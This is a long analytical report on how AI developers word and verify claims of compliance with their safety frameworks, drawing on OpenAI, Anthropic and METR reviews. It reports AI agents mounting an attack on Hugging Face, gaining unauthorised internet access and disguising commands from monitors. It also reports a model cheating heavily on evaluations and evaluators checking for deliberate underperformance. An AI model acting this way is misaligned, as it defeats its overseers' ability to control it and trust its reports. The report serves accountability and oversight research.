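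Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed grounds for saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. In the system card, however, it admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. It also described results in simulated networks that suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from end to end. Such automation comes close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, which gives a cyberattack as its example. Other evidence supported OpenAI's claim, since the model solved none of the multi-stage cyber scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

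OpenAI used two standards of proof in one document. It treated the model as High for cyber capability because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it.

An earlier revision helps explain the missing test. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI split up its Model Autonomy category and made long-range autonomy a "Research Category", a label for capabilities that it was still working out how to measure or that might weaken its other safeguards. OpenAI commits to measuring its "Tracked Categories" at each covered deployment, but makes no such commitment for Research Categories. If OpenAI's reading is right, it had made an important safeguard depend on a capability it had not committed to test.

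OpenAI also could not claim that it had the safeguards anyway. It was monitoring internal use of the model, but not in real time, and it conceded in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a formal safeguards report would require.

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI had time to do so, since it wrote in the November 2025 system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". By December it was planning as though each new model could cross it, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the problem, but outsiders will reasonably be suspicious when a company clarifies a rule on the day it first matters and the clarification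 excuses the company.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Gallagher pointed out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

The Hugging Face attack revived the argument in July. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the model behind it "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean…*). OpenAI will now find it hard to use its February defence for its newer models, although it could still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment". The attack does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

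A second dispute over wording began at the same time, when several safety experts told Nolan that the newer models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. Under one definition, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston thought that the models were Critical on a plain reading, but accepted that the phrase "of all severity levels" was open to argument because the attack may not have involved the most severe kind of flaw. The framework also has an alternative definition, which is a novel attack carried out from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a broad goal, regardless of the severity of the flaws involved. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

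OpenAI promised in February to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, and has since widened its monitoring to all agentic uses of Astra, a later model. These steps should make a repeat less likely, but they can't settle what the April 2025 text required of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Which document, and which version

Anthropic has two frameworks that a compliance statement could refer to. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that law and other regulatory requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary account of what it considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

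Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy cover different risks. Anthropic announced that the compliance framework covered cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage and loss of control. GovAI noted that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations in version 3.0 of the voluntary policy. A customer worried about hacking would therefore learn little from a statement that Anthropic had complied with version 3.0.

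Gallagher, a campaigner, describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner than the voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. He thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against it because it was "designed to be easy to pass". There is a reasonable argument for keeping two documents, because if every voluntary promise became legally enforceable, a company's lawyers would advise it to promise less. The drawback is that the more detailed promises have no legal force.

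A reader also needs to know the version. Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and GovAI compared it with the earlier text. These are some of the changes:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable | No such promise |
| Protection of model weights from state-level attackers | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
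| Automated AI research | First threshold: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic must then make a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Threshold: a model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic need not make that case |
| Rivals' safeguards | An escape clause for lowering safeguards if rivals did not have similar ones | A commitment to try to match rivals' better safeguards where the cost is similar |

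Anthropic also added the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it kept the safeguards already in place.

Changes like these can make a compliance statement true without any change in the company's conduct. Suppose that in early 2026 Anthropic had a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher but came nowhere near doubling the pace of AI progress, and that it had not written the required case about the risks. It would have gone from breach to compliance on 24 February without changing the model or its safeguards.

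Anthropic said it revised the policy partly because capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone, and that governments had been slow to act. It could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's spirit.

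The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on version 3.0, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments as a result. OpenAI gave more practical reasons for its April 2025 revision. It was releasing models more often, needed evaluations that could keep up, and had learned from using the first version.

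GovAI's reviewers disliked Anthropic's revision at first, mainly because of the change to the pause commitment, but came to think that being honest about constraints was better than leaving in promises the company would not follow. They still worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Their preference for honesty seems right, as long as the company is equally open when it attests that it is following the framework. Readers who remember the old promise to pause will assume it still stands unless the company says otherwise.

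### Fixing the criteria in advance

Northmere can avoid most of these problems by fixing its criteria before the year begins.

1. Name the document, the version and the dates. Northmere might attest to version 2 of its framework from 1 January to 31 December. If it publishes version 3 in July, it should judge its conduct before the change against the old text and its conduct afterwards against the new one. It should also list each duty that it removed or loosened, and a new version should not cancel a duty that had already fallen due.

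2. Number the duties. Northmere should copy out every sentence that contains a duty, give it a number, and record what triggers it, when it falls due, who is responsible and what evidence would show a failure. Any controls go under the same number. It should also list the sentences it left out and give its reasons, so that a reviewer can object if it has passed off a duty as an intention.

3. Settle ambiguities before the event. The best way to find them is to invent awkward cases. Does a run count if it crashes in the first minute? Has Northmere monitored a run if the software started ten minutes late? If five of the 12 missed runs had crashed early, the company would have an obvious motive to decide afterwards that crashed runs don't count. For a conditional duty, Northmere should name the test that decides whether the condition holds, and say what happens if no reliable test exists. The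 safest rule is that the duty applies unless the company can rule the condition out.

4. Record who interprets the text. Some cases will come up that nobody foresaw, and the person who decides them should not be the one whose product launch depends on the answer. Northmere should date each decision, write down the reasons and show them to the reviewer. A decision that loosens a duty should apply only to later conduct. If the reviewer still cannot tell what a duty requires, Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer could report that compliance is impossible to determine, which is more useful to a reader than a pass based on the company's own interpretation.

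## Wording the developer's own statement

Northmere has numbered its duties and collected its records, so it can now write its statement. Many of the sentences that real developers publish sound alike, but different facts would make each one false.

### Facts, beliefs, precautions and plans

In each sentence of its statement, a developer may report a fact, express a belief, announce a precaution or describe a plan. The examples below come mainly from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, its June card describing the model Mythos 5, and the introduction to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic uses CB-1 for capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for those relevant to making novel ones.

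| Wording | Kind | Evidence behind it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with its "strongest set of safeguards to date" | Fact | A comparison with OpenAI's earlier safeguards | Whether they are strong enough |
| Anthropic's internal measures "do not show" that AI has doubled its pace of development | Fact | The company's own measures | Whether those measures would detect a doubling |
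| Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" | Belief | Tests and expert judgement | How much help, and with what |
| OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity | Precaution | Test scores past the thresholds | Whether the model had the capability |
| Anthropic aims "to make sure" that its models' benefits exceed their costs | Plan | None needed | Whether and when it will succeed |

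Comparisons need particular care. "Strongest to date" would be true of a company whose safeguards had gone from terrible to poor.

"Treat as" can also leave unclear whether a developer found a capability or assumed it as a precaution, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber capability. Anthropic wrote in its Opus 5.5 summary that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which could mean either.

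Developers sometimes rely on a belief about a model's safety instead of testing it. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model in a setting that uses more computing power in parallel. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk. OpenAI put this judgement about which tests to skip in the system card, where readers can question it. In the Deep Think case, by contrast, a Google spokesperson had to explain that the older model's evaluations applied.

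Anthropic states many of its likelihood judgments in words. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. The four supporting claims are each weaker than this conclusion, with two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". The reasoning can still be sound, because four independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds of something together cut those odds to a sixteenth. But if models behave well because they recognise a test, several pieces of evidence could be misleading at once, and the combined evidence would be much weaker. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

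A developer can misquote its own commitments. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised reports on the risk of sabotage by later models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the promise at first covered "all future models" exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities. On 10 February the company corrected this to "all future frontier models", to match its original commitment. The same day, Anthropic's policy page described the promise as covering frontier models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5. The word "frontier" might exempt a small model that beat Opus 4.5, and "clearly" could exempt one that beat it narrowly. The inconsistency looks careless rather than deliberate, but Northmere should copy its commitments word for word.

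Staff can also promise more than the written policy contains. Karnofsky, the Anthropic executive who led the policy's rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to think the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In his view, a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes should call it a current intention. Karnofsky told another critic that people should expect a completely new kind of risk framework to change dramatically. Both points are fair, and a developer could address both by including the word "currently" in the original promise.

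### A close reading of the Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The summary of its system card contains threshold decisions, a risk rating and ordinary test results, often in neighbouring sentences. None of these is a statement that Anthropic followed its policy.

A threshold decision is a yes-or-no judgment. For example, Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 counts as CB-1 but not CB-2, and that the model's AI research abilities had not produced the doubling of pace that the company uses as a threshold.

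The CB-2 decision relies heavily on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. In July, Anthropic had similarly judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Anthropic had called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Comparing each model with the last is a sensible way to save work, but a mistake about one model carries over to models compared with it.

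Anthropic had also revised the CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern" in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the threshold changed from significantly helping threat actors to functionally substituting for scarce human expertise. He calls this a strictly harder test for a model to meet, and objects that Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in a system card. His objection seems right, because in June Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors, and that belief might have been enough to cross the threshold under the older wording, as Mowshowitz gives it.

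For AI research, the threshold decision depends on two qualifiers, "sustained" and "AI-attributable". Anthropic wrote that its measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". This is compatible with METR's finding that the company's pace had roughly doubled in a year, because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips, and a recent jump may not yet count as "sustained". A reader who missed the qualifiers would think that one of the organisations was wrong.

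In its risk rating for misalignment, Anthropic writes that its overall assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophic harm is low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covers events only up to 15 July, about ten weeks before the release of Opus 5.5. Anthropic also had newer evidence from its automated behavioural audit, which tests Claude in thousands of simulated scenarios. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores to date on this audit. So the rating combines an argument about older models with the company's own tests of the new one. Unlike a threshold decision, the rating has no stated point at which the risk would no longer count as "low".

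The cyber findings are mostly test results. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on all the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card", a phrase that leaves room for evaluations the company did not report. Anthropic had seen "no indication" that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities and had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way of getting round its safeguards. How much these two statements are worth depends on how hard Anthropic looked. It also chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms. This statement combines a precaution with a plan and gives no end date.

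After its decision on AI research, Anthropic wrote: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." METR (2026) published its own summary of its part in that testing. It had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called the evaluation preliminary. It did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment.

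The remark therefore confirms that outsiders tested something close to the question Anthropic had answered, and that their findings did not contradict its answer. It does not confirm that Anthropic applied its threshold correctly, and METR's work does not support the CB-2 decision or the low rating for misalignment. "Consistent with" is also weak, since the same findings could be consistent with a model slightly over the threshold.

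METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary itself. Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. This arrangement is reasonable as long as readers know about it. But Anthropic's launch page said only that external evaluators, including METR, had tested the model before release. The next sentence praised the model's results on Anthropic's own alignment audit, so a hurried reader could easily think METR had given a view on alignment, which it had not.

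### The pressure on the wording

The people who word these statements work for the developer, which may lose a great deal if they choose the wrong words. Karnofsky gave an example from Anthropic's earlier policy, whose higher thresholds covered advanced help with weapons and dramatic acceleration of AI research. The company's leadership saw a reasonable probability that models would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve the required protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it about as severely. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he thought it would have done the public little discernible good.

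He felt the pressure in judgements about safeguards as well as capabilities, because staff also had reason to say that protections were on track. His account of it deserves some weight because it does not flatter his employer. But outsiders cannot easily check his assurance that the company's judgements stayed reasonable.

This kind of pressure does the most damage when the tests are unclear. Even an honest evaluator is in a bad position when a test is subjective and one of the answers would be expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

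One reply is that precautionary classification eases the pressure on evaluators to deny that a model is dangerous, because the company can apply the safeguards without declaring that it is. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with a set of protections called ASL-3. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the relevant risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. If Anthropic had waited for such evidence, it would have gone without those protections all that time. It applied the same logic to its sabotage reports, which it committed to write whether or not a model had crossed the threshold.

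This works only while the precaution is not too burdensome. A company may accept stricter filters as a precaution but is much less likely to accept a pause of several years. It can also apply the precaution to some capabilities and not others, as OpenAI did when it assumed High cyber capability in GPT-5.3-Codex but not long-range autonomy.

Anthropic's rewrite dealt with the most burdensome cases by removing the implied promise to pause. Karnofsky argued that it is easier to be honest in a Risk Report when the conclusion doesn't trigger a severe self-imposed consequence. He is probably right, but the public loses a promise in return for that candour. Where a safeguard is practical, precaution seems the better remedy because it protects people while experts continue to argue about the capability.

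### Admitting shortfalls

The October 2024 announcement in which Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy is a useful model for a developer that has to admit something. Besides the three-day delay and the weak testing techniques, the company listed two more shortfalls:

- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update.
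- It had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to allow for further growth in the model. It relied on observations and rough predictions instead.

The item about the autonomy evaluation is the most interesting because Anthropic counted an ambiguous case against itself. OpenAI also disclosed an ambiguity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but it adopted the reading under which it had complied. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack was a much more serious admission than anything on Anthropic's list. But OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about an attack on another company, while outsiders would probably never have learned of a three-day delay.

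An admission makes a company's other claims somewhat more credible. A company that can report a three-day delay must have compared its dates with its deadlines, and it has shown that it will publish at least some bad news. Similarly, Anthropic reported in the Opus 5.5 card that, in agentic tests without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated.

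But small shortfalls are easy to admit. Anthropic itself chose the four items and judged how serious they were, and a company with a serious breach could publish the same list and leave the breach out. Anthropic also wrote that it needed to improve its process for tracking compliance, which was candid but leaves some doubt about whether that process had found everything. It responded to three of the four shortfalls partly by changing the policy's text.

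Readers would learn more if the company described how it looked for shortfalls. "We checked 60 duties and found four shortfalls" is much more useful than "a small number of instances", because readers can see how many duties the company examined and a reviewer can repeat the work.

### Who signs, and on what basis

AI developers could borrow a model from New York's financial regulator. Section 500.17 of NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) requires a financial firm, by 15 April each year, either to certify that it "materially complied" with the rules during the previous calendar year or to acknowledge that it did not. In an acknowledgment, the firm must identify every section with which it did not materially comply, describe the nature and extent of the failure, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it has done so.

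The choice is fairly new. JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that under the earlier version, a firm could not certify compliance if it had discovered any lapse, however minor or quickly corrected. A single unmonitored run would have stopped Northmere from certifying under a rule like that. Such a strict rule also gives a firm an incentive not to look for lapses. Under the current version, Northmere would have to decide whether missing 12 runs was material, which depends on what those runs were.

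The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign the certification. If the firm has no such officer, the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity signs instead. NYDFS also requires the certification to rest on data and documents "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" material compliance, and the firm must keep its supporting records for five years in case the department asks for them.

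This scheme's weakness for AI is that a firm certifying material compliance does not have to list its smaller lapses in the filing. The regulator can ask for the records, but the public can't. An AI developer should therefore publish its exceptions whichever option it takes. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety framework should both sign, after seeing the full list of runs, the exceptions, and any decisions made during the year about how to interpret the framework.

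They also need to hear from staff, because if an engineer switches off a monitoring system, perhaps only a nearby colleague knows. In December 2025, Anthropic published its policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how it worked at the time. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside tool. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer. Other misconduct fell under separate policies that Anthropic had not published. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an updated version with more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation.

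AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, noted that OpenAI had published its own in October 2024, while Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published none or only fragments as of December 2025. It welcomed Anthropic's commitment to internal and external reviews of the system but wanted figures on its use and outcomes. It also cited data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that, in 2021, whistleblowers had first reported internally in 75% of successful cases and 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented. The high retaliation figure is unsurprising because most people report internally first, but it is still a good reason to offer anonymity.

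An officer who receives the complaints and signs the statement has a conflict of interest. Northmere could send a copy of every complaint to a board member outside management, who would tell both signatories how many there were and which remained unresolved.

### Northmere's statement

Northmere's communications team might produce something like this:

> Northmere takes safety extremely seriously. We believe we are in full compliance with our industry-leading safety framework. We closely monitor our frontier models, independent experts have tested them, and we have seen no evidence of dangerous behaviour.

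A lawyer might find something to defend in most of that paragraph, apart from "full". Suppose the records show that nine of the 12 missed runs took place during a three-day failure of the monitoring service, and that an engineer started the other three outside the usual system. A better statement would read:

> Version 2 of our safety framework required us to monitor every training run and test run of our frontier models (duty 14). From 1 January to 31 December we carried out 1,200 runs. We monitored 1,188 and missed 12, so we did not fully comply with this duty.
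>
> Nine of the missed runs took place from 3 to 5 March, when our monitoring service failed. An engineer started the other three in August, outside our scheduling system. Two of those three tested the hacking abilities of an unreleased model.
>
> We have since examined the logs of ten of the 12 runs and found no dangerous actions. We have no usable logs for the two hacking tests and do not know what the model did in them. Since 1 September, our systems have blocked any run that starts without monitoring.
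>
> We counted the runs from our computing records. No outside party has checked the count. This statement covers duty 14 only. We do not claim that monitoring would detect every dangerous action or that the risk from our models is low.
>
> Signed by the chief executive and the head of the safety framework, 20 January

The revised statement omits the opening sentence about seriousness because no evidence could show it to be false. It also omits "industry-leading" because a framework can be the best in the industry and still be weak.

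"We believe we are in full compliance" expressed a belief about the present. The new version gives the framework's version number, the duty, the dates and the count, so a reviewer can check it against records. It also includes the admission "we did not fully comply". Northmere's lawyers may prefer "substantially complied", but the duty covers every run and the company missed 12.

The statement replaced "closely monitor" with "1,188 out of 1,200 runs" and described the other 12. The two hacking tests are its most embarrassing detail and also its most useful, because without them a reader would probably assume that the 12 runs were routine.

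The claim of "no evidence of dangerous behaviour" was misleading because nobody had monitored those runs. Northmere can now make a narrower claim about the ten runs whose logs it has examined, and it admits that it does not know whether the other two showed dangerous behaviour. The repair starts on 1 September, so next year's reviewer can look for unmonitored runs after that date.

The reference to independent experts was removed because they had tested the models, not Northmere's compliance. If the company wants to mention them, it should explain in a separate sentence what they tested, how much access they had and whether it could edit their conclusions.

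The last paragraph also gives the source of the count. Anyone who wants to challenge the figure of 1,200 can start by checking the computing records, as the two people who signed should already have done.

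## Setting the limits of an outside review

Northmere admits in its statement that no outside party has checked its count of runs. If the company hires a reviewer to check it, they must first agree on the scope, meaning the models, units, risks, period and evidence the review covers. These choices can change the result even if the reviewer is honest and makes no mistakes.

A review limited to scheduled runs from 1 April to 31 December would correctly find that Northmere had monitored every one. But Northmere failed to monitor 12 other runs, nine in March and three outside the scheduling system. A customer who read the finding would be unlikely to realize that the review's scope excluded all 12, including two that tested an unreleased model's hacking abilities.

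### What the scope has to settle

One brand can cover several companies, so a review needs to name the legal entity it covers. If Northmere sold its models through one company and trained them in a subsidiary, a reviewer could examine the seller thoroughly and never see a training run. A review could also miss tests that contractors run for Northmere.

The scope also has to specify which models the review covers and whether they include unreleased ones. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a review limited to released models would not have covered that model.

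Readers can easily misjudge which risks a review covered. In November 2025 METR concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier models. That conclusion covered two dangers: AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and models acquiring the resources to run independently of people. METR did not assess the model's alignment or the risk that someone would misuse it, for example to make a biological weapon. It also left out sabotage inside OpenAI, partly because a convincing assessment might have needed much closer work with the company.

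The period a review covers matters because systems change. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, although OpenAI was expanding it at the time, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They published a summary on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A hurried reader in October could have thought that the vulnerabilities remained or that the reviewers had confirmed the fixes.

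The choice of sites to review matters when a company rents computers or has offices in several countries. A reviewer who visits only Northmere's head office might never learn that one team runs its tests on rented machines abroad.

Whatever the reviewer leaves out should appear in the report, especially if a reader would expect to find it there.

### Four kinds of evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a compliance review into four kinds. The last column of this table applies them to the five claims Northmere could make about its year.

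| Kind | Examples | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: how the company intends to govern itself | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by managers | Adoption |
| Procedural: how it puts those intentions into practice | Process documents, approval emails, interviews with the people in charge of a process | Design, and part of operation |
| Operational: what staff do day to day | Staff interviews, meetings, following one piece of work from start to finish | Design, and operation if the evidence spans the period |
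| Technical: the models and the systems around them | Logs, monitoring tools, test results, the reviewer's own tests | Operation, every run if the records are complete, and part of the risk claim |

An engineer who starts a run outside the scheduling system probably doesn't write a memo about it, so a reviewer who reads only documents may never find out. A colleague might mention it in an interview, and the computing records would show it.

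Technical evidence is usually the strongest, but models can tamper with it. After the Hugging Face attack, METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. Northmere's reviewer should therefore prefer records that the models under test cannot edit.

In the cheapest review that Homewood and colleagues outline, a Big Four accounting firm looks only at structural evidence, such as organisation charts. This evidence could support a developer's claim that it has adopted its safety framework, but it would not show that anyone monitored a run, however well known the firm is.

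Developers have a good reason to withhold some evidence. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions such as escorts, secure reading rooms and a record of every file a reviewer opens. METR and Redwood accepted similar conditions for their summer pilot. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

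### Taking the developer's word

Northmere's reviewer can search only the computers it knows about for unmonitored runs, so it would ask managers to sign a statement that there are no others. This statement is a management representation, a written assurance from the developer that the reviewer may not have verified.

Financial auditors routinely collect these statements, but under the international auditing standard ISA 580 they are not sufficient evidence on their own. Requiring a signature discourages managers from knowingly making false claims, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes. For example, some of the OpenAI leaders who handled the July incident might have signed, in good faith, a statement that agents were not communicating without permission.

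METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max makes it easy to separate what OpenAI told METR from what METR checked. OpenAI gave these assurances, among others:

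- It had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results.
- It did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were true. It had run the model on its own software tasks, tried it with different supporting software and searched the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It found none but called this evidence weak. The evidence would have been even weaker if the assurance about training had been false, because the model might have learned to keep such signs out of its reasoning.

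METR (2026) disclosed in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR understood that the team would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

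METR also declined to endorse its main measurement, the length of task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR still judged, partly from other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Evaluators don't usually come this close to a compliance finding, but METR's judgment doesn't show whether OpenAI carried out the framework's procedures.

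In 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

### The scopes that METR accepted

OpenAI limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. By OpenAI's account, agents had gained unauthorised internet access by 26 May, a month before the period began. Someone who read only METR's report could therefore understand the attack accurately but underestimate how long the problem had lasted.

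METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to METR's conclusions, except those noted in the report. METR had not seen OpenAI's own report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

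METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. Most reviewers who hope to be invited back presumably feel the same pressure, though few admit it.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports start differently, because the company writes the argument and METR looks for flaws in it. When METR reviewed a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it asked for assurances like those on its GPT-5 checklist, then followed them up in writing and in interviews with employees. Anthropic based its case mainly on information it made public, and METR commented on whether the few redactions were appropriate. METR's review of the August 2026 Risk Report relied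 on much more non-public data, so METR's right to disclose important redactions mattered more.

METR and Redwood accepted worse terms for their summer pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions, so a reader can't know whether the summary lacks a technical detail or an important finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

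### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining AI behaviour, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. This table sets them beside METR's earlier work:

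| Reviewer | What it examines | How long | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, at OpenAI | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site | No fee, free model access | METR wrote the report, OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR and Redwood, at OpenAI | The monitoring system as of 21 July | 21 July to 11 August | No fee to METR | Public summary only, OpenAI could redact |
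| METR, at Anthropic | The Risk Report's argument about automated research | Unclear | No fee to METR | Anthropic could redact, METR could disclose important redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether it would notice | Four months, six people | Unclear | Apollo will publish two reports, OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | No fee to METR | Unclear |
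| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Unclear | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

METR accepts access and computing from developers but no compensation, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The marketing firm Stan Ventures reported that OpenAI's general policy in 2025 was to offer assessors funding or subsidised computing, and never to tie payment to favourable results. Even when payment does not depend on the results, an assessor might worry about losing the next contract.

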